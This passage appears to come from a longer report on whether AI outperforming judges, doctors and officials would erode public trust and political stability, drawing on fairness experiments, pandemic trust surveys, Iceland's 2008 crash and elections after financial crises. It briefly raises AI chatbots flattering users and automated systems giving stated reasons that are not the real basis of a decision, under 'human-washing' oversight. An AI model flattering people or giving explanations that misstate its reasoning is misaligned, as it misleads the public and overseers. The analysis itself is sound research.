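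Where people disagree about values, as they do about how to weigh unemployment against inflation, experts' protection from being outperformed by AI has no obvious end. But a central banker's doctorate does not show that she makes such choices well. Law degrees and civil service examinations mostly test the part of the job that AI is taking over. Judges who set sentences and officials who use discretion will have to justify their authority on other grounds, such as who appointed them and who can remove them.

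The public may also decide that AI outperforms professionals without waiting for a measure. Posner told his audience that AI already writes polished opinions that are difficult to tell from a judge's. A litigant who finds the AI's opinion clearer and more patiently explained than the court's may conclude that it is also wiser on questions where nobody can check.

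## What makes people accept a decision

In a 1990 study, described in *Obeying the Law in America*, the American psychologist Tom Tyler compared three reasons people obey the law in everyday life. The strongest was the belief that the law is morally right, followed by legitimacy, the belief that the authorities are entitled to obedience. The perceived risk of getting caught had the least influence.

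Superior knowledge is not on that list. If Tyler is right, a court could keep most people's obedience after AI outperformed its judges, if people still felt the court treated them fairly. Steps 2 and 3 of the worry about AI depend on a different assumption, that people defer to professionals because they think them the most competent people available and will stop once they think a machine is better.

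### Feeling fairly treated

Judges in Chicago's traffic court used to dismiss the case of almost anyone who turned up, because they thought the trip was punishment enough for a minor offence. Drivers went home with no fine and no record, but when Tyler interviewed them, he found that they were angry. They had wanted to present their evidence and hear a ruling on whether they deserved the ticket.

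Tyler names four things that people usually look for in a fair procedure. They want a chance to give their side, and they want a neutral decision-maker who relies on facts and applies rules consistently. They also want to be treated with dignity and to feel that the authorities considered their needs and were honest with them. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, group the first two as fairness in making the decision and the last two as fairness in personal treatment.

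A machine could do well at being neutral and at letting people be heard. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 applied the law more consistently than federal judges did, and a chatbot has unlimited time to listen. It is less clear that a machine can show people respect. A law degree doesn't guarantee any of these qualities, though legal training presumably helps with neutrality.

Fair procedure could be especially useful in a divided country. Tyler reports that people from different economic, social and ideological groups often disagree about which outcomes are fair but largely agree about what makes a procedure fair. For example, a landlord and a tenant may disagree about who should win, but both can want a judge who reads the lease and lets them speak.

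The evidence that fair treatment changes what people do is weaker than the evidence that it changes how they feel. Tyler cites a 1997 study in which people who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months. But drivers who rarely speed may also be more polite when stopped, and so get friendlier treatment. A survey would then find that drivers who felt fairly treated obeyed the law more afterwards, even if the officer's manner had made no difference. *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, a review of policing research, argues that fair procedure has social value in its own right and makes more modest predictions about its effect on compliance.

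Expertise may matter more where people distrust the law. In Tyler and Mentovich's review of research on the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States and Europe, a sense of obligation to obey the law helped motivate people to follow mask and distancing rules. Trust in science and strong community norms also helped, particularly where trust in law was low. If that pattern is general, a country where people already have little trust in courts and ministries depends more on its scientists and doctors, and would lose more if people stopped deferring to them.

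### Agreement and credentials

UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose* describes three studies in which the psychologist Mertcan Güngör and two colleagues compared credentials with political agreement. In the first, 208 people said which qualities they looked for in an expert, on subjects from skincare to police brutality. They put relevant degrees, research experience, recognition by peers and moral character at the top, and looks and height at the bottom. In the second, 498 people read invented biographies of experts. They trusted the better-qualified experts more, and an Ivy League diploma or a large social media following also raised their trust slightly.

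In the third study, 1,776 people read about a fictional researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The author was described as either a physician with years of research experience or a mechanical engineer with almost no relevant experience, and as pro-choice, pro-life or silent on the question. Credentials increased readers' trust, but agreement with the author mattered more than twice as much. Readers trusted an engineer who shared their view as much as a physician whose view they did not know, and trusted a physician who held the opposite view no more than an engineer. Pro-choice and pro-life readers were equally biased toward authors who agreed with them.

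Abortion is close to the hardest subject to test, and this result is partly reasonable. Someone who thinks abortion is killing has little reason to take moral guidance from a pro-choice doctor, since a medical degree doesn't settle moral questions. Grundmann's distinction between specialists and advisors applies here. Politics would probably have had a much smaller effect in an experiment on how to treat a rash.

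But when the readers trusted an author for sharing their politics, they also misjudged the facts, rating the author's degree as more relevant and experience as more extensive than the biography warranted. So people's beliefs about who is competent depend partly on who agrees with them, which complicates step 2. The father in the custody case may well conclude that the chatbot that agreed with him is better at law than the judge. Someone whose chatbot contradicts them about abortion may decide that it is badly made. On charged subjects, then, people could come to believe that AI is superior without any improvement in AI, especially if it flatters them, or fail to believe it despite a large improvement.

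Two survey experiments, run in Finland in early 2025 with 2,546 respondents, varied the expert's employer. In the first, people read about a report on inflation, climate change or immigration that came from the Finnish government, a university research group or a think tank. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the report was to be true and how desirable it would be for the government to change its policy in response.

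| Compared with a report from the government | Likely to be true | Desirable to change policy |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 8 points higher | 3 points higher |
| Think tank | No clear difference | 7.5 points lower |

A doctorate alone cannot explain this pattern, because a think-tank economist may have the same degree as a university one. Finnish think tanks often have visible ties to parties and interest groups, and people may have doubted their neutrality. The university's advantage on truth was also larger for inflation (13 points) than for climate change (5) or immigration (7), which divide Finns more sharply.

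The Finnish results seem to conflict with the American ones. The university's name raised belief in a report by nearly 8 points more among people whose views the report contradicted than among people whose views it supported. Perhaps those who liked the conclusion needed no further persuading. Still, the result suggests that a body with a reputation for independence can get people to believe some unwelcome news, at least in a country with fairly low polarisation. The American readers were in nearly the opposite situation, judging a single author with a known position on abortion.

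In the second Finnish experiment, respondents rated a proposal to ban legal demonstrations. Its average acceptability was 23 out of 100, and it scored 4.5 points higher when it came from university researchers than when it came from the government. The effect is small and the proposal was very unpopular, but the result does show that trusted expertise can make a breach of democratic norms slightly easier to accept. A government might hope for a similar gain by citing an AI with an excellent record.

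### A hearing before a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports the experiments closest to a court setting. Each of 1,710 Americans received one of three stories about a 25-year-old named John Smith, and the decision goes against him in all three. He seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or awaits sentencing for manslaughter after robbing a bank, where a frightened teller died of a heart attack.

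Each participant read that either a human or an algorithm had decided the case. The stories also varied in whether John got a hearing and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

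Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human, a difference Chen and colleagues call the human–AI fairness gap. The gap was not reliably larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, although a sentence involves moral judgement and far higher stakes. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58.

Hearings and understandable decisions raised ratings. In the second experiment each added about 0.29 points on average, so together they roughly matched the drop from replacing the human with an algorithm. But they helped human judges at least as much as algorithms. The table gives the average ratings predicted by Chen and colleagues' statistical model of the bail experiment.

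| | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

If both judges improve, the gap stays about the same. It looks slightly wider in the table, but the change is small enough to be chance. An algorithm catches up only if it offers something the human court doesn't, which Chen and colleagues call algorithmic offsetting. In some places it realistically could. For example, a tribunal that decides thousands of small claims on paper and sends a two-line letter at the end could give everybody a hearing before a machine. A murder trial already has a hearing and published reasons, so a machine would have nothing to add.

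Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker was right, and rated how thorough it was, how well it understood John and whether John would feel he had a say. Chen and colleagues used these answers to work out why the algorithm seemed less fair. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and voice for only 2 per cent. The four factors left about 30 per cent unexplained.

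These shares are encouraging for anyone who wants robot judges, because engineers can improve accuracy and thoroughness more easily than they can make a machine understand John. But the method assumes that beliefs about accuracy cause judgments of fairness, and the researchers note that nobody can verify this from the data. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might call it unfair first and then, when asked, guess that it is often wrong. People had also read that the algorithm was highly accurate and still doubted it, so a published error rate might not persuade them either.

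The participants were observers whose own bail was not at stake. The experiments also date from 2020 and 2021, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. A machine that asks John a sensible follow-up question might make a better impression than one that transcribes his speech.

### Reasons that fit the case

Giving reasons for a decision works better than holding a hearing at closing the fairness gap between human and automated decisions, at least for routine government decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans three refusals. An Afghan asylum seeker could not move to a centre near his sister, a mother could not get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student could not get onto a master's course. Half saw a letter signed by an official, and the other half saw one stating that the decision was fully automated.

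The letters gave different kinds of reasons. In the daycare case, the most basic letter only expressed regret that there was no place. A second added that the office had followed the applicable regulations, and a third described the criteria. A fourth said that no place was free at the centres the mother had named. A fifth said that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further from home.

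More detailed explanations got higher ratings. Even the empty sentence about applicable regulations raised ratings by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Telling the mother why she in particular had been refused raised them by 0.8 points when an official decided and 1.2 when a machine did. These specific reasons narrowed the gap between decisions by officials and by machines from over 0.47 points with vaguer letters to about 0.2. The gap was no longer statistically detectable for the refugee and the student, but it remained for the daycare place.

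An office that automates its decisions could write such letters cheaply, since a language model can produce a specific explanation for every applicant. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision, a problem Eric Posner raised about AI judges, and people who read a clear letter have no way to tell. The sentence about applicable regulations is a reason for concern, because it had an effect even though it told readers nothing.

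### A human who barely looks

An easier way to close the gap is to have a human make the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 7,651 people, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants read about a decision made by a human judge, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. This hybrid arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human hardly examined the case.

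This result suggests that step 3 of the argument that AI will undermine courts' authority may never happen, because judges can use AI and keep the public's approval. It also suggests that public approval is a poor guide to whether anyone is checking the AI. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight could make a badly flawed automated process look legitimate.

Suppose an algorithm handles 1,000 bail applications a year and gets 100 of them wrong. The court hires a reviewer who spends one minute on each file, corrects five of the mistakes and overrules ten good decisions. The court now makes 105 mistakes. A careful reviewer, who costs ten times as much, corrects 40 mistakes and overrules five good decisions, which leaves 65. If the public rates the two arrangements as equally fair, a court that cares mostly about public opinion and its budget will hire the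 cheaper reviewer.

The hybrid worked completely for White participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. One possible reason is that a human judge is less reassuring to people who expect human judges to treat them badly. Tyler notes that minority citizens in America widely lack confidence in the police and courts. Other findings fit this explanation. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the research, in which Black participants also thought the algorithm less fair than a human, but by a significantly smaller margin than White participants did. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, in which people generally preferred human judges but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

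So the people with the most reason to distrust the existing courts, whose distrust would predate AI outperforming judges, may be the most willing to try a machine and the least reassured by a token human.

Job applicants show a similar blind spot about human review. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. In some systems, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. In others, the AI rejected some applicants first and a human chose among the rest. Compared with leaving everything to the AI, the first arrangement raised a system's chance of being chosen by 29 percentage points and the second by 26. Applicants noticed the difference, but they valued the second arrangement almost as much even though no human would read their application if the AI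 rejected it.

People may still care about substance and use the presence of a human as a rough signal of it, as they use diplomas, because they cannot inspect the process. But earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues cite suggest that having a say also matters in itself. People judge a procedure fairer when they can speak, even if they speak too late to change the decision. They are also far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answer, even when the adjustment allowed is too small to improve the answer much.

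None of this requires the human to be an expert. Wang and colleagues mention a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. If the same is true of courts, a government could replace some judges with cheaper reviewers and lose little public confidence. Credentials would then matter less, even though people still insisted on a human reviewer.

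### If people come to believe that the AI is better

Chen and colleagues suggested in their robot-court article that greater accuracy might eventually erode the fairness gap where good accuracy data exist. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test because they varied accuracy and human involvement separately. Each hypothetical system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. Some systems also offered an explanation, a right to ask for a human from the start, a human review after rejection or an independent audit for bias.

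Applicants seem to have wanted a human for more than catching the AI's mistakes, because they wanted one no less when the AI made fewer mistakes. Human involvement raised a system's chance of being chosen by 29 points when the error rate was 10 per cent, 29 points when it was 20 per cent and 24 points when it was 30 per cent. The value of an appeal also hardly changed with the error rate, although the purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes.

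Better accuracy can outweigh the preference for a human, though it does not remove it. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent made a system more attractive to applicants by 28.5 points, slightly more than adding a human did (27 points on average). Applicants were therefore about equally drawn to an AI deciding alone with a 10 per cent error rate and a system that included a human and had a 30 per cent error rate.

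By a rough calculation, an AI would have to be about 19 percentage points more accurate than a human to be chosen as often. An accuracy gain of 20 percentage points raised the likelihood of being chosen by 28.5 points, and being human raised it by 27. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such averages as a rate of exchange, and the result may not carry over from hiring to medicine or law, but the figure is useful for comparison.

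| | Errors with humans | Errors with AI | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department cases in Microsoft's test | 53% | 20% | 33 |
| Choice of law, federal judges against GPT-5 | 48% | 0% | 48 |
| The imaginary benefits office | 11% | 6% | 5 |

By this standard, the AI's lead in diagnosis and in choice of law would be large enough to win people over if they believed the figures. In the benefits office, most claimants would still prefer the officials. Where humans make fewer than about 19 mistakes in 100, people would not prefer even a perfect machine. Professionals who are already fairly good at their jobs may therefore be quite safe from step 3, however good the AI becomes.

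The calculation extrapolates beyond the error rates the experiment covered, and people might see a machine that is never wrong as fundamentally different from one that errs 10 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err. One wrongly jailed defendant on the evening news could harm an AI court's standing more than years of good statistics would help it.

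The researchers also don't know why people value human involvement. The reason may be dignity, or distrust of systems that answer to nobody. Applicants may also have suspected that appeals work poorly when a system makes many mistakes, which would hide any extra value they placed on correcting those mistakes.

### Accepting without approving

People often put up with uses of AI that they tell researchers they dislike. According to surveys that Wang and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Americans said in 2023 that they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help with hiring decisions. Yet the share of American organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, and people kept looking for jobs.

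Wang and colleagues' participants showed the same inconsistency. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it 3.24. About 8 per cent clearly doubted its legitimacy and clearly intended to apply anyway. This group fits Weber's point that people may submit to authority without believing in its legitimacy. A steady stream of applications is therefore weak evidence, for an employer or a ministry, that applicants accept the system.

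In other studies, people preferred the machine. Henning and Langenbach list several, including some on traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. Opinion seems to depend on the task, and sometimes on how the researcher describes it. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey reported in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 42 per cent of Americans found it acceptable to use a computer's risk score for people up for parole and 56 per cent did not. A majority of that size is unlikely to keep a parole board from trying such scores.

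Medicine differs from all of these because a doctor mostly gives advice. Tyler and Mentovich point out that people don't need to feel obliged to follow advice that is in their own interest, but they may still reject it if they mistrust the motives behind it. A patient comparing her doctor with a chatbot therefore has to judge both which is more often right and which she trusts to put her interests first. She could trust the doctor more in this respect even if the chatbot is more often right. Advertisements might make a chatbot harder to trust, as might payment for each procedure in a doctor's case.

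Unlike a losing litigant, patients can also leave. Wang and colleagues think the value of fair procedure still needs testing where people have no other employer, or court, to turn to. Other research they cite found that procedural fairness matters most to people whose outcome is bad, such as the father who lost custody. If he thinks a machine decided his case and a judge merely signed the order, he may obey it and resent it, which compliance statistics would not show. Or he may defy it by bringing the children back late and hiding some of his income.

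Courts could respond with more threats, but Tyler doubts that threats achieve much. He cites a review of research on drug use in America, in which people's estimates of their chances of being caught and punished explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in use. Tyler and Mentovich add that surveillance and penalties can crowd out people's own reasons for obeying, so an authority that starts to rely on them needs more of them later.

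## What followed earlier falls in trust

Steps 4 and 5 of the worry about AI are that people who stop deferring to professionals also stop complying with the professionals' institutions, and that politics then becomes unstable. No country has yet gone through this because of AI, so the best guide we have is what people did after they lost trust in doctors, officials and governments for other reasons.

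### Doctors and hospitals during COVID-19

Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues surveyed 443,455 American adults between April 2020 and January 2024 for *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5 per cent to 40.1 per cent, with declines in every social group.

Part of this fall was a return from an unusual high. According to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a long-running poll, 36 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the medical system in 2019. The share rose to 51 per cent in 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, and fell back to 38 per cent by 2022. Perlis and colleagues started measuring in April 2020, so the fall they recorded probably began near the top of the same surge.

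Most people also lost less trust than the headline figure suggests. "A lot" was the highest of four possible answers. *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, re-examined the same data and found that the share answering "a lot" fell by 22 percentage points before 2023, while the share answering either "a lot" or "some" fell by 6. Most people who changed their answer moved down one step. In mid-2023, under 3 per cent of Perlis and colleagues' respondents did not trust physicians and hospitals at all.

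Americans' trust in their own doctor hardly changed between September 2024 and August 2026. The share who were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider gave trustworthy information about public health went from 88 to 87 per cent (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). This fits Herzog's point that people follow the advice of staff at their local hospital whatever they think of experts in general.

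In spring and summer 2023, 86 per cent of Perlis and colleagues' respondents who trusted physicians and hospitals a lot had had a COVID vaccine, against 68 per cent of the other respondents. If trust caused that whole difference, moving 31 per cent of the population from the first group to the second would lower vaccination by about 6 percentage points (31 per cent of 18). That is a small drop in compliance for such a large drop in trust, but it could still do a lot of harm with a disease like measles, which spreads easily once vaccination falls much below 95 per cent.

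Trust in doctors probably did not cause the whole difference in vaccination, much of which seems to reflect a wider habit of trust. Perlis and colleagues compared people with similar backgrounds and found that the odds of vaccination were 4.9 times as high among those with a lot of trust in doctors as among those with none. If half of those with no trust were vaccinated, a ratio of 4.9 would mean that 83 per cent of those with a lot of trust were. Adjusting for political party hardly changed the ratio, but adjusting for trust in scientists and in other people generally cut it to 1.9, or 66 per cent in the same example.

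Refusing a vaccine could also cause distrust of hospitals, for example if the refusal leads to an argument with a nurse. To check this, Perlis and colleagues looked at unvaccinated people who answered two consecutive surveys. Those who had a lot of trust in the first survey had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of being vaccinated by the second. So refusal cannot explain all of the distrust. A third factor, such as growing up in a family that dislikes all officials, could still explain both the distrust and the refusal.

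The evidence linking lost trust to deaths is weaker still. Perlis and colleagues recorded vaccinations but did not track deaths. They cite a review of 47 earlier studies in which patients who trusted their physicians reported better health but did no better on objective measures. Lost trust presumably led to some deaths through missed vaccinations, since the vaccines saved lives, but these surveys can't show how many.

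In a March 2026 survey of 1,002 American physicians, 45 per cent said that misinformation had led patients to refuse recommended care, and 49 per cent said it had led patients not to follow their treatment (*The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled*, Medical Economics, 2026). These are percentages of doctors, not patients, and a doctor with two such patients out of 2,000 might well say yes. Only 3 per cent named AI chatbots as the biggest source of the misinformation, while 48 per cent named social media.

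### The CDC and the party in power

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, lost more trust than doctors. Melchinger, Omer and colleagues (2025), in *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, surveyed four separate samples of about 700 to 850 people. The share with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82 per cent in February 2020 to 68 per cent that May and 56 per cent in June 2022. In September 2024 it was 60 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. Over the same period, confidence in people's own doctors fell by only 6 per cent.

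How bad the loss of trust in the CDC looks depends on the question asked. In 2022, 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the agency was doing an excellent or good job, and 56 per cent of Melchinger and colleagues' respondents had high confidence in it. Yet in a poll that February, 74 per cent said they trusted its health recommendations. Many people evidently trusted the agency's advice even though they thought it was doing badly.

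The later figures come from *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation, 2026), which asked the question about recommendations again after a change of government.

| Trust the CDC's health recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| Everyone | 77% | 50% |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., President Trump's health secretary, took office in February 2025, replaced the CDC's leaders and narrowed its routine vaccine recommendations. Republicans' opinion of the agency had already fallen. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) shows that the share of Republicans who rated its work excellent or good dropped from 70 per cent in 2019 to 16 per cent in 2021. By September 2026, 32 per cent of Republicans gave it those ratings, compared with 20 per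 cent of Democrats.

People seem to have been judging who was in charge, since the qualifications of the CDC's scientists can't explain swings like these. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026), the public was much more confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026) puts the figures at 67 and 43 per cent. Many Americans, then, still give weight to a scientific career even when they don't trust the institution around it.

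Partisanship also makes it hard to predict compliance from trust. A Democrat who distrusted the CDC in 2026 may have done so because it had moved away from what most doctors recommend, and would then probably have kept vaccinating her children. A Republican who distrusted it in 2021 was more likely to be refusing a vaccine. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 77 per cent of the public, including majorities in both parties, still wanted schools to require vaccination. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, also found that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines, although about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier.

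Step 4 therefore happened only in part. An expert agency lost much of its standing, but most people kept doing most of what it used to recommend, because they also heard it from their own doctor or their child's school. If people came to doubt those local sources too, vaccination could fall much further.

### Iceland after the banks failed

In October 2008, about 85 per cent of Iceland's banking sector collapsed within a few days. The banks had grown to nine times the country's annual output, and the government could not rescue them. In *Political Trust in Iceland*, Vilhelmsdóttir (2020) used surveys going back to the 1980s to trace what happened to public trust.

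| A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in | 1999 | 2009–10 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 72% | 39% | 44% |
| Justice system | 73% | 67% | 65% |
| Civil service | 56% | 60% | 68% |
| Police | 83% | 92% | 93% |

The first two surveys were about ten years apart, so something other than the crash might have caused the changes. But a separate series on politicians, with more frequent surveys, also suggests that the crash reduced trust. The share of Icelanders who thought that politicians in general, or many of them, were trustworthy fell from 38 per cent in 2003 to 14 per cent in 2009, six months after the crash.

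Every Saturday from October 2008, people gathered outside Iceland's parliament to demand that the government and the heads of the Central Bank and the financial regulator resign. In January 2009 the crowds grew, banged pots and pans, and clashed with police. The government stepped down, a temporary one took over, and the left won an early election in April. The new leaders replaced the senior management of the Central Bank and the regulator.

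Whether the events in Iceland count as instability depends partly on the definition. Protesters forced out a government, but voters chose the next one at an ordinary election, and nobody proposed abolishing the civil service or the police. The share of Icelanders who said that most people can be trusted even rose, from 41 per cent in 1999 to 51 per cent in 2009–10.

Bankers and regulators, many of them trained experts, failed most obviously. Icelanders responded by removing individuals, and the offices survived. The institutions that people dealt with directly seem to have kept the public's trust by behaving well. Vilhelmsdóttir attributes the rise in trust in the police to their mild handling of the protests, and the rise in trust in the civil service to reforms that began in the 1980s to reduce favouritism. This roughly fits Tyler's research on fair treatment.

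Openness did not restore trust in Iceland's politicians. A parliamentary inquiry produced a nine-volume report, and by 2018 a special prosecutor's cases had led to prison sentences for about 35 people. Vilhelmsdóttir cites research arguing that these revelations made people more distrustful. The share of Icelanders who thought corruption among politicians was rather or very widespread rose from 30 per cent in 2003 to 77 per cent in 2009, and was still 67 per cent in 2016. A ministry might likewise lose trust if it published its officials' error rates next to an AI's, as a fair test of the two would require.

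Iceland's economic output recovered to its old level by 2017, but trust in parliament did not. Icelanders had also become less patient with their leaders. The prime minister resigned in 2016 after leaked papers showed that his wife held money offshore, and a government fell the next year. Both times the country held an early election.

### Elections after financial crises

Politics in other countries has become less stable after their banks failed. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to extremes*, studied more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies over about 140 years. After a financial crisis, governments' majorities shrank and far-right parties' share of the vote rose by an average of 30 per cent in relative terms, for example from 6 per cent of the vote to about 8. In a VoxEU summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, the same economists report that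 the rise comes within five years of the banks getting into trouble.

Normal recessions and severe non-financial economic shocks did not have this effect, so hardship alone is unlikely to be the reason. One possibility is that people can blame a financial crisis on bankers and regulators who had claimed to know what they were doing. If so, a failure by experts, or by an AI that officials had called better than experts, may be more dangerous politically than bad luck that does equal harm.

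Blame does not always stay with the experts. In an earlier version of the same research, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) noted that the extreme right often blames minorities or foreigners after a crisis, and that voters seem particularly attracted to this. But Iceland's first election after its crash moved to the left.

An average gain of a third would rarely bring a far-right party to power. But Germany had a banking crisis in 1931, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from 18 per cent in 1930 to 37 per cent in July 1932. German democracy ended within a year. Mass unemployment, a recent military defeat and a constitution with wide emergency powers all contributed, so the result can't be attributed to the bank failures alone. Still, it shows that step 5 can happen in a country with a highly trained civil service, most of which kept working under the new rulers.

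### Elected and unelected institutions

Iceland's pattern is common. Political scientists have pooled 3,377 surveys carried out in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. In the 89 democracies among them, the share of people who trust parliament fell by an average of about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019. On average, trust in the police rose by about 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system showed no clear trend. In most individual countries trust in parliament went up and down without a trend, but it fell in about 36 democracies and rose in only six.

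Implementing institutions, the bodies that apply the law, mostly hire on qualifications, and trust in them held steady or grew. Trust fell in members of parliament, who need no qualification. This is some evidence against the view that the public has turned against credentialed people.

Public trust in the police has a downside when people despise their representatives, because it would help a leader who wants to rule without parliament. Livermore's argument about friction also applies, since an obedient public gives officials less reason to refuse a bad order.

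America looks worse on trust than the average democracy. The table uses Gallup's annual poll to show the share of Americans with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in five institutions. The party figures are for June 2026 and come from small subsamples.

| | 1998 | 2020 | 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 58% | 48% | 45% | 75% | 31% |
| Medical system | 40% | 51% | 28% | 30% | 26% |
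| Supreme Court | 50% | 40% | 27% | 52% | 12% |
| Criminal justice system | 24% | 24% | 17% | 22% | 13% |
| Congress | 28% | 13% | 9% | 14% | 4% |

Americans' trust in their courts and police has fallen since 1998, while trust in those institutions has held steady or risen in many other democracies. Some of the American decline has identifiable political causes. Confidence in the Supreme Court fell from 36 per cent in 2021 to 25 per cent in 2022, the year it ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* lists that ruling among the likely reasons. Democrats objected to how the justices used their legal training, which was as good as ever.

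The medical system is different because the parties hardly disagree about it. Heumann and Steinhubl (2026), in *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking*, describe an older series in which the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running medicine fell by about 13 points between 1990 and 2022, to 33 per cent. They attribute the fall mainly to cost and poor access. In a survey they cite, at least three-quarters of patients who did not trust their own doctor gave reasons unrelated to medical knowledge, most often that the doctor spent too little time with them.

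Americans were losing confidence in medicine long before AI could diagnose anything, for reasons other than doctors' competence. An AI that was only more accurate than doctors would not address the reasons people give. One that was also free, available at any hour and able to give patients as much time as they wanted would address nearly all of them, and people might switch to it without comparing error rates.

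### When American states stopped licensing doctors

In these cases people lost trust but the credentials stayed in place. In the United States in the 1830s and 1840s, by contrast, most of the states that licensed doctors repealed those laws or removed the penalties. The sociologist Paul Starr describes this in a history of American medicine.

Much of the pressure against medical licences came from followers of Samuel Thomson, a New Hampshire farmer who sold families the right to use his system of herbal remedies. They thought ordinary people could treat themselves, and attacked licences as a monopoly, much as Posner did a century and a half later. Regular doctors then bled their patients and dosed them with mercury, so a family that stuck to herbs may well have been better off. The licences had never had much force, since in many places an unlicensed healer risked little more than being unable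 to sue patients for unpaid fees.

For the next few decades, regular doctors competed with herbalists, homeopaths and anyone else who set up in practice. States began to bring licensing back in the 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1889. None of this threatened the government, and the civil war that began in 1861 was over slavery.

This episode resembles the worry about AI more closely than COVID or the Icelandic crash does, because patients had a rival to turn to and many of them thought it was as good. State legislatures then followed public opinion and repealed doctors' privileges by ordinary votes. But doctors at that time had little to do with running the state. Nobody needed a physician's signature to claim sick pay, and the government depended less on medical advice than it does now. The repeal shows that a profession can lose its legal standing peacefully, though it is much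 weaker evidence about courts or tax offices, because people cannot choose a different one.

### Why distrust and order can coexist

The US criminal justice system still functions even though only 17 per cent of Americans have much confidence in it. The wording of Gallup's survey partly explains this. Another 41 per cent said they had "some" confidence, and 39 per cent had very little. Vilhelmsdóttir points out that such surveys can't separate people who are sceptical of an institution from people who actively distrust it. A sceptic may complain about a court and still turn up for jury service.

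Distrust also often attaches to whoever is in charge, and elections can change who that is. Vilhelmsdóttir describes research on how a flexible party system lets protest parties carry discontent back into elections. Alternation between the two parties does something similar in America. Gallup found Republicans 13 points more confident in institutions than Democrats in June 2026, after years under President Biden when Democrats had been more confident. People who expect their own side to return to power have a reason to tolerate the other side's judges and officials for a while. They would lose that reason if they came to think their party could never win again, or if a machine that no election could replace made the decisions.

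Some people also obey because, as Weber noted, they see no acceptable alternative. A government that relies on this may not discover how little support it has until it asks for a sacrifice, such as a new tax or a lockdown.

AI could give people who distrust an institution an alternative they previously lacked. An American who distrusted hospitals in 2021 could stay at home, look things up online or see another doctor with the same training. By early 2025, about half of Americans used chatbots, and some people ask them for medical advice. Patients who distrust doctors can now go elsewhere more easily, but defendants still can't opt out of the courts. If lost trust reduces compliance, the effect should therefore appear in medicine well before it appears in the courts.

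## When a credential stopped leading to office: China after 1905

The other possible source of instability is people who trained for a profession and then find they are no longer needed in it. The best-studied case is China. In 1905 its rulers abolished the civil service examinations, the main route into the elite, and six years later a revolution ended the monarchy.

### The examination and its quotas

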